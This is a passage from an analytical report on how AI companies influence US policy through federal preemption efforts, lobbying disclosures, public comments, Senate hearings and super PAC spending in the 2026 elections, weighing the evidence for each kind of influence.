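| 1 July 2026 | Proposed FTC statement | Would treat conflicting state laws as preempted | Not a statute |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers in three areas | No floor vote |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Would displace only weaker state laws | Under discussion |

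The 99–1 vote was a clear defeat for preemption, but not all 99 senators necessarily wanted strict AI rules. Some wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or performers' rights, and others may have disliked adding a major policy to a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was instrumental in the defeat, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). She also introduced her own AI bill. An attempt to pass preemption through the defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

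Trump's executive order told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't itself repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state AI laws.

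The one major legal challenge ended without a court ruling, so it did not test that argument. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department each sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have pushed Colorado into the change, or sped up a retreat that state politicians already wanted.

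The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It offered companies preemption in exchange for new federal duties. Large developers would have to give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A violation that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California. But the audits and the broadest limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

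House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its drafters then split it into 11 bills, because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees.

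One of those bills, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules. Its requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would not affect state rules for people who use AI systems. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal proposal yet, but predicted that it might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or big companies.

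Democrats will be able to set the terms of AI bills when they take control of Congress in January, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would set federal minimum standards and let states keep stricter rules. It would also add audit and disclosure requirements for companies whose AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

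A federal floor would remove much of what companies want from preemption, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Trahan would also need Republican votes, since Senate bills usually need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

### Did companies weaken the laws?

Changes to AI safety bills in California and New York support the view that technology executives and elected officials influenced them. California dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the audits, and New York cut its maximum fine for repeat violations by 90%. According to City & State New York, California's SB 53 became law after significant changes at the behest of wealthy AI developers.

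Legislators still won something in every case compared with the law before 2025. Developers must now publish safety plans they could once keep private, and a state can fine them for breaking those plans. Business groups opposed SB 53 to the end and lost. The laws also put the fullest duties on the richest developers, so they don't fit the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which big companies use regulation against small rivals. Becker's account fits better. SB 53 passed with Anthropic's endorsement, while SB 1047, which Anthropic supported only hesitantly, was vetoed. Two bills are too few to show that the endorsement caused SB 53 to pass.

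Both readings can be right because they use different baselines. Comparing a draft with the final law can't show which reading is better or how much of a change companies caused. Suppose two legislators each want a maximum fine of $3 million. One drafts a bill with a $30 million maximum, expecting to bargain, and the other proposes $3 million from the start. Both bills become law with a $3 million maximum. The comparison would suggest that companies removed 90% of the first fine and none of the second, though they may have had the same influence over both.

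Influence can also come before the first draft. Wiener knew what Newsom had vetoed, so he had reason to leave some duties out of SB 53, and comparing versions of the bill would not show those omissions as cuts. A company's request for a change that was later made also does not prove much about the company's influence if a governor and a group of experts wanted the same change for different reasons.

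Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that the longer Congress waits to preempt state AI laws, the harder preemption becomes, because states keep passing different laws. Those differences also give companies a reason to accept federal audits in return for uniform rules, so legislators in California, New York and Illinois may have influenced the June draft.

The RAISE Act is the best case for telling these explanations apart, because the legislature's text, Governor Hochul's offer and the final agreement are all available. Evidence is missing on what companies told her office between June and December 2025, and on whether she had already decided to copy California before hearing from them.

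## Lobbying, public comments and congressional hearings

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that lobbies Congress or the executive branch must file a public report every quarter, which reveals a little of what it tells officials in private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on lobbying from July to September 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026). Meta spent slightly more than all three together, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

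The figures for Alphabet and Microsoft below are a quarter older. They and Nvidia's earlier figure come from Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. The other earlier figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Recent quarterly spending | Earlier quarter, for comparison |
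|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (July–September 2026) | $5.8 million (July–September 2025) |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million (April–June 2026) | $3.6 million (July–September 2025) |
| Microsoft | About $3 million (April–June 2026) | $2 million (July–September 2025) |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million (July–September 2026) | $1.25 million (April–June 2026) |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million (July–September 2026) | $1.6 million (January–March 2026) |
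| OpenAI | $1.53 million (July–September 2026) | $1 million (January–March 2026) |

Infobae also cites a higher total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three reported figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but those can't fully explain it, because the reported figures have the same sum whatever method each company used.

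These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million would pay for about half an hour of the computing it has agreed to rent from SpaceXAI. It could easily afford ten times as much, so its rising spending is better evidence of its attention to Washington than of its influence there. By Issue One's count, the six companies had 324 lobbyists between April and June, about three for every five members of Congress.

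### What the filings leave out

| A company must report | It need not report |
|---|---|
| Its total spending on federal lobbying | How much it spent on each bill |
| The bills and other issues it lobbied on | Whether it was for or against them |
| Which chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted | Which officials they met, when, or what they said |
| The names of its lobbyists | Contacts by employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying |

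Chief executives rarely spend a fifth of their time lobbying, so their calls to the president would normally not appear in these filings. The calls that Trump reportedly received before he cancelled the signing of his AI order in May 2026 could all be missing from them. The law also exempts testimony to Congress and written comments on proposed rules, since those are usually public.

Infobae reports that Nvidia counts its lobbying using a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. The tax definition includes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the general public, but covers fewer federal officials.

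The missing positions are a bigger problem. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls in their latest filings, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic has publicly asked for strict controls, and Nvidia makes the chips that such controls keep out of foreign markets. A total for "AI industry lobbying" may therefore include money that the two companies spent against each other. This possible conflict also makes it hard to accept the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

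Sometimes a filing matches a later decision. OpenAI lobbied over the summer for antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, and in September the White House Accord approved meetings between competitors. The timing is consistent with influence, but the filing doesn't give the dates of OpenAI's contacts. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that declared spending alone isn't enough to show that a public decision changed.

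Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute and advised the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, is more confident. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), she says AI companies lobby both to deter regulation and to win government support for the industry. She concedes that they lost badly when they asked Congress to override state AI laws, but credits lobbying for the lack of binding federal rules. Trump's dislike of AI regulation would explain the absence of such rules just as well.

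### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

Before issuing a binding rule, a federal agency must normally publish a draft, then invite and consider public comments. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering ideas. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on AI.

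1. They searched federal notices for AI terms and chose 40 dockets, or case files, from ten agencies. Each one was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.
2. They collected 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664.
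3. They used a language model to extract the citations from each comment, and checked its accuracy on 101 comments that they had marked up by hand.
4. They sorted commenters into six types and cited sources into four: research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They then compared commenters, adjusting for the length of each comment.

The second column below shows the paper's estimated rates applied to a comment of typical length. The other two columns compare each group's citations with those of businesses. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

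| Commenter | Expected citations | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.2* |

As the table shows, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of what they cited was websites. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature. They also found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so unusually often. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of the total, made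 55% of all self-citations, and they included universities and civil society organisations as well as businesses. Any danger may therefore come from a few organisations, in any sector, that keep submitting their own evidence.

The result is weaker evidence against capture than it looks. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so a company can leave the detailed legal argument to its association. A citation count may also miss the information that gives a frontier developer its advantage. If OpenAI tells an agency what its unreleased model can do, there is no published source to cite, and the agency can't easily check the claim. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a decision, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to regulation.

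Research on other kinds of federal rules comes closer to measuring effects. Early studies found little sign that business comments carried extra weight. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) disagreed in *A Bias Towards Business?*, which Tran and colleagues cite among studies that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, particularly those from well-resourced groups, to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom over policy.

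Both findings can be true. If an agency grants 20 of 100 requests from businesses and 5 of 100 from everyone else, it rejects most business requests but still grants them at four times the rate of others. As with bills, comparing a draft rule with the final one misses any earlier influence on the draft.

### Whose requests matched the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments to help shape its AI Action Plan and received 10,068. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely for *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, and used a language model to classify the full set. Big technology companies mostly wanted fast development and light regulation, though Anthropic asked for more safety rules than the others. Advocacy groups and academics put more weight on fairness, accountability and legal remedies for people harmed by AI.

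The Harvard paper came out in June, a month before the plan, so it shows what each commenter asked for but not whether the plan adopted it. IAPP later compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The table combines the Harvard paper with IAPP's comparison.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| More energy and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others | Included, with looser environmental rules |
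| AI education and retraining | Amazon, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and many others | Included |
| A federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms | Partly included, as a threat to withhold some federal money from states |
| Compulsory tests if models pose critical national security risks | Anthropic | Support for evaluations, but no requirement |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | Absent |
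| Protection against copyright infringement | Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals | Absent |

The companies that wanted faster building and fewer rules did best. But Trump had ordered "barriers" to American AI leadership removed in January, before his staff asked for comments. Companies could read that order and ask for things he was already likely to give them, much as Dahl's chameleon senator joins the winning side before the vote. A match between a company's requests and the plan is therefore poor evidence of influence.

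Requests that went against the administration's wishes are a better test of influence, and they mostly failed. Axios (2025) reported that after the plan came out, Anthropic said strict export controls and transparency standards were still "crucial next steps". The number of comments also made little difference, at least on copyright. Thousands of individuals raised the issue, but the plan gave them nothing, and in his speech announcing it Trump argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it holds back innovation.

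The issue of state laws shows why counting comments can mislead. IAPP lists the threat to states' funding among the ideas that departed from the comments' main themes. Yet the Harvard paper found that several of the industry's richest companies had asked for a federal override of state laws. A count of themes across 755 organisations gives OpenAI the same weight as a small professional society, but the White House may not weigh them equally.

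### How witnesses framed the choice for senators

Congress can narrow a debate by choosing who testifies at its hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated.

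- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman mentioned climate change and curing cancer, while admitting that OpenAI's systems could not yet do these things. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed similar benefits without the caveat.
- Nobody can stop it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the "genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."
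- American companies carry American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach.

Leach argues that these ideas make limits on AI seem impossible or unpatriotic before anyone has debated them. She cites Lukes, who described this kind of power.

Leach's evidence that industry caused these beliefs is weaker. She says witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight as industry alone. The industry count reaches 13 only if it includes people with mixed or past ties, such as Helen Toner, who voted to fire Altman, and Yoshua Bengio, who had called for a pause in training. The largest claim about benefits, that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, who had also called for a pause.

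The order of events also makes it harder to show that senators got their ideas from executives' testimony. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally used it at the third. Senator Chris Coons raised concerns about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before Gupta testified at the fifth. The senators could have picked up these ideas from other executives, but also from newspapers or each other. Altman also proposed at the first hearing that a new agency license the most powerful models, but Congress never created one. Executives may have done more to make some options look unrealistic than to get their own proposals passed.

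### Can safety work be used against regulation?

According to Tran and colleagues, *Anti-Regulatory AI* by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) similarly shows that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A company can cite its own tests when telling officials that a legal requirement is unnecessary. IBM's comment on the Action Plan fits this pattern, since the company recommended voluntary impact assessments instead of compulsory outside audits.

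The best reply is that regulators need the same technical work. A law can't require a useful test that nobody has developed, and companies' voluntary practices sometimes become legal requirements, as their safety frameworks did under California's SB 53. In its comment on the same plan, Anthropic used safety risks to argue for mandatory testing.

Yew and Judge could answer that SB 53 still lets each company decide what to promise. A fair way to judge a company is by whether it resists when legislators try to make its own safety practices compulsory. By that standard Anthropic's record is mixed, since it endorsed SB 53 but had earlier asked for SB 1047 to include less enforcement before harm occurs.

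### Small effects in public, large ones in private

Studies of agency rulemaking suggest that public comments have modest effects on rules, while accounts of phone calls and White House meetings suggest that one conversation can change national policy. The two sets of evidence concern different kinds of decisions. Agencies write most rules through a long procedure that leaves a record, and courts can reject a rule if the agency ignored serious objections. Trump, however, could cancel the signing of his own order in a morning without having to justify the decision in court.

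Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that even written AI policy tends to take the form of letters to one company rather than rules that apply to everyone. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, summarises the Financial Times article containing his remarks. Lutnick's directive on Claude Fable 5 was such a letter. A company that receives one has good reason to send its leaders to Washington, and there is no docket for anyone else to comment on.

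How researchers choose cases widens the gap. Suppose officials make 100 decisions about AI and reverse three of them because of private calls. A study of all 100 would find that calls changed 3% of the results, which sounds trivial. Journalists would write about the three reversals, and their readers might conclude that calls decide everything. Both accounts would be accurate. The three reversed decisions could still matter more for safety than the other 97.

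Companies can also choose between public comments and private contact with officials. An executive who can reach the president, perhaps partly because he donates to campaigns, has little need to fill a comment with citations. Business comments with few citations could therefore mean that companies have little influence or that they exercise it elsewhere, and researchers can't tell which from the comments. Case histories can overstate influence, because they often depend on anonymous sources and rarely include the calls that achieved nothing.

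No federal agency writes binding rules for the release of frontier models, so public comment on proposed rules, the procedure researchers can study best, barely applies to the highest-stakes decisions. If Congress created such an agency, companies would have to put more of their arguments in writing, where rivals and critics could answer them, though they would probably also keep contacting the White House directly.

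## Campaign spending and the 2026 elections

A company that can't persuade a legislator can try to replace her through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats.

This money could change who wins, make sitting legislators afraid to propose strict rules, or help donors get meetings with whoever holds office. The elections produced plenty of evidence about the first effect. There is less evidence about the other two, and most of it comes from outside AI.

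### Two networks and their donors

Two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated the spending. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Public First formed to oppose it (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). The spending totals in the table come from NDTV Profit, and some of the donation figures come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

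| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Main known donors | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($20 million); Dario Amodei ($1 million); employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
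| Arm that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

The two totals together far exceed the $79 million White counted, partly because White included only federal races. Leading the Future, for example, also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

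Anthropic gave its $20 million to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which passes money to the network's super PACs. Such nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors, so the public knows about the gift mainly because Anthropic announced it.

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as both networks together. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of it went into Texas, where his Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, lost. Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026) quotes Wired's calculation that more than 99% of Musk's traceable spending on races decided by the day after the election went to races his side lost. His spending reveals little about AI policy because he also makes rockets and cars, and he backed Republicans generally while endorsing a slower pace of AI development that Trump opposed.

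### The attack on Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future picked its first target, Alex Bores, a co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. He was nowhere near the front of a crowded field, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). The group said in an early ad that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

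Leading the Future eventually spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent another $3.3 million supporting him. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), spending on this primary equaled about a third of what AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate seats.

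Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future had not targeted him. He told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take direction from either of them, then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

It is hard to say whether the $8 million caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had put $10 million behind him. WYSU reports that the spending seems mainly to have raised Bores's profile. A critic of Leading the Future, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), said that the backlash had carried Bores to "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. If so, Leading the Future's influence was negative in Dahl's sense, because it helped the candidate it opposed. But Public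 First's larger campaign reached the same voters over the same months, so nobody can separate the two effects.

Even if the attack caused Bores to lose the primary, it barely changed the position on AI of whoever would hold the seat. But it would have kept a specialist out of Congress, and a co-sponsor may put less work into an issue than someone who became known for it. White told WYSU that one junior member was unlikely to have an enormous impact on any law, and that the networks mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

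The message lost Leading the Future support from donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, about three times what the group had spent on Bores. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why an 85% win rate means little

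Both networks claimed success in November. A few days after the vote, NDTV Profit's count had 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85%) winning seats in Congress and 10 of Public First's 17 (59%) winning their races. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so its final rate could reach 90%.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which may be why it looks much more effective. The example below reproduces both win rates using an invented split between safe and close races. It assumes that safe candidates always win, candidates in close races have a 50% chance of winning, and the money has no effect.

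| Invented network | Safe seats won | Close races won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs many safe candidates | 34 of 34 | 7 of 14 | 41 of 48 | 85% |
| Backs few safe candidates | 3 of 3 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 17 | 59% |

The two networks have identical records in close races. One has a higher overall win rate only because it also backed 31 candidates who would have won without its help.

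The crypto industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, did something similar in practice. Its spokesman claimed that its candidates won 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by competitiveness, using slightly different totals. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). About half of Fairshake's spending backed losing candidates.

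The AI networks also lost several contested races. The table draws on Stan and on White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
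| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques won the primary and lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

These results are weak evidence that the money failed, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and a war in Iran. Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, and $4.8 million of badly spent money can't explain a swing that large. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so support from the AI industry may also have hurt her. The same national swing helped Manny Rutinel beat Evans in Colorado, so Public First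 deserves little credit for his win.

The November elections also tested the networks less than headlines suggested. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on general elections, less than a fifth of its total, and mostly on safe seats. It spent $27.4 million on primaries, where it thought money would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Public First also largely stayed out of general elections.

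Voters may not have known that AI policy was at stake. White's election guide points to what the super PACs' ads "won't talk about". An ad that leaves out AI can help elect a candidate, but it gives her no mandate for a particular kind of AI law. Some ads did mention AI, including the early attack on Bores. Another AI group ran an ad in Kansas that promoted the technology and warned that left-wing politicians would try to regulate it. The ad supported a Republican senator, who lost.

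### Meta, Google and the California legislature

Tech companies did better in California's legislative races. They also had more reason to care about these races, because California has passed a frontier AI law and Congress hasn't. A Meta-funded committee that openly backs candidates receptive to "AI innovation" spent $2.6 million on five Democrats, at least three of whom won, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). Another committee, California Leads, mostly funded by Meta and Google, spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. Grow California, funded mainly by Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent another $24 million in the same way.

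A state Assembly race is the best evidence that this money can change who wins. In April, internal polling put Ada Briceño, a labour leader, well ahead of Mark Pulido, a city councillor. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido got through the June primary and won the seat in November. Both candidates were Democrats, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain why he overtook her.

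Briceño blames the spending for the loss, but a losing candidate might do so whatever the cause, and campaigns don't always release accurate polls. Still, the case fits Culpepper's theory that business does best in politics when few people are paying attention. Most voters have probably never heard of their Assembly candidates, so $9.2 million of advertising can supply much of what they know about them, whereas US Senate candidates already get frequent news coverage.

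California Leads and Grow California say they are not promoting any particular issue. They wanted to elect moderates, and a moderate Democrat may still vote for strict AI safety rules. Larsen spent money both to elect business-friendly legislators in California and to defend Bores in New York. The new legislators' votes on AI bills will show how much influence Meta and Google gained from their spending.

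### What Fairshake taught legislators to fear

In 2024 the crypto industry spent about $40 million on the Senate race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit almost at once. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage in Congress came from members' fear that they would be targeted next.

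Brown won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him out. He had lost in a good year for Republicans and returned in a terrible one, which explains both results at least as well as the industry's money does. But the threat could still work, because a senator who believed Armstrong in 2025 had reason to keep quiet about crypto whether or not Fairshake had really beaten Brown.

There are signs that AI money has had a similar effect. Wilkins's *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* reports that Democrats were warned against offending the industry's donors, and quotes the remark that "In a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing." In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, says Leading the Future set out to intimidate lawmakers. Neither article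 identifies a bill that anyone dropped.

Some politicians clearly were not afraid. Lasher promised tougher rules on the night he won. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to abandon his AI transparency bill, won a seat in the state senate. In Florida, Byron Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million to help him become governor. These cases can't show how common fear is, because fear mostly leads to what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecisions, which don't make the news.

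The fear should be weaker for AI than for crypto. Crypto's critics had no wealthy industry faction behind them, but Public First spent almost twice as much defending Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued just before the primary that crypto's campaign strategy doesn't work for AI. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more attacks on the scale of the one against Bores. But a person familiar with its strategy said it was unlikely to repeat that negative campaign, according to a press report republished by Encode, a group that favours AI regulation.

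### Does a donation get a meeting?

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like meeting people who agree with them. Donors would therefore get more meetings than other people even if their money had no effect. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment from the summer of 2013 that avoids this problem.

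1. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet co-sponsored the bill.
2. In each district, the group recruited about a dozen of its own members who had given money to political campaigns.
3. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records, ideology and districts. They picked one office in each group at random.
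4. CREDO Action emailed every office to ask for a meeting. It described the visitors as "local campaign donors" to the chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the rest. The emails were otherwise the same.
5. The researchers recorded the most senior person each office made available.

| Whom the visitors could meet | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
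|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Visitors known to be donors met with higher-ranking people, but they did not clearly get more meetings. They were about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff. The emails never said that the visitors had given to that particular member, so being known as donors was enough.

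The experiment was small. Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. It also can't show that the meetings changed policy. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and the House never voted on it.

Applying the result to AI executives takes some guesswork. Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for rich donors who give large sums. But Altman or Jensen Huang could probably see most senators without giving anything, because senators want to hear from the people who run the industry, so a donation would add little to their access. It may matter more for a venture capitalist or an Anthropic engineer whom nobody in Congress has heard of.

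Leading the Future also has a reason to back candidates who don't need its help, since its support can gain it access to them. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, co-author of the federal preemption draft, among the candidates the super PAC supported in primaries. The money may have earned some goodwill, but he already favoured federal preemption.

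### What the new Congress has promised

The members elected in November have only made promises so far, because they take their seats in January 2027. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, said that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new majority. Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Valerie Foushee, whom Public First helped win a close primary in North Carolina, said she would demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, will join her in the House.

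The winning candidates that Leading the Future supported don't all agree with it. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California came closer to its position, saying that a federal law should preserve American innovation and competitiveness. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

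Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, stressed the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which lets Republicans block AI regulation on their own. But Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, which would also take 60 votes. If Congress deadlocks, the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force.

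## What experts and voters say about who has power

Most voters tell pollsters that the government should set safety rules for AI, but their answers mostly describe what they would like to happen. Researchers have also asked policy experts how much power AI companies already have. Some experts know about meetings that don't appear in public records or lobbying reports. But they can only say how influential companies seem, because they can't observe what an official would have decided without the meeting.

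### Seventeen interviews about capture

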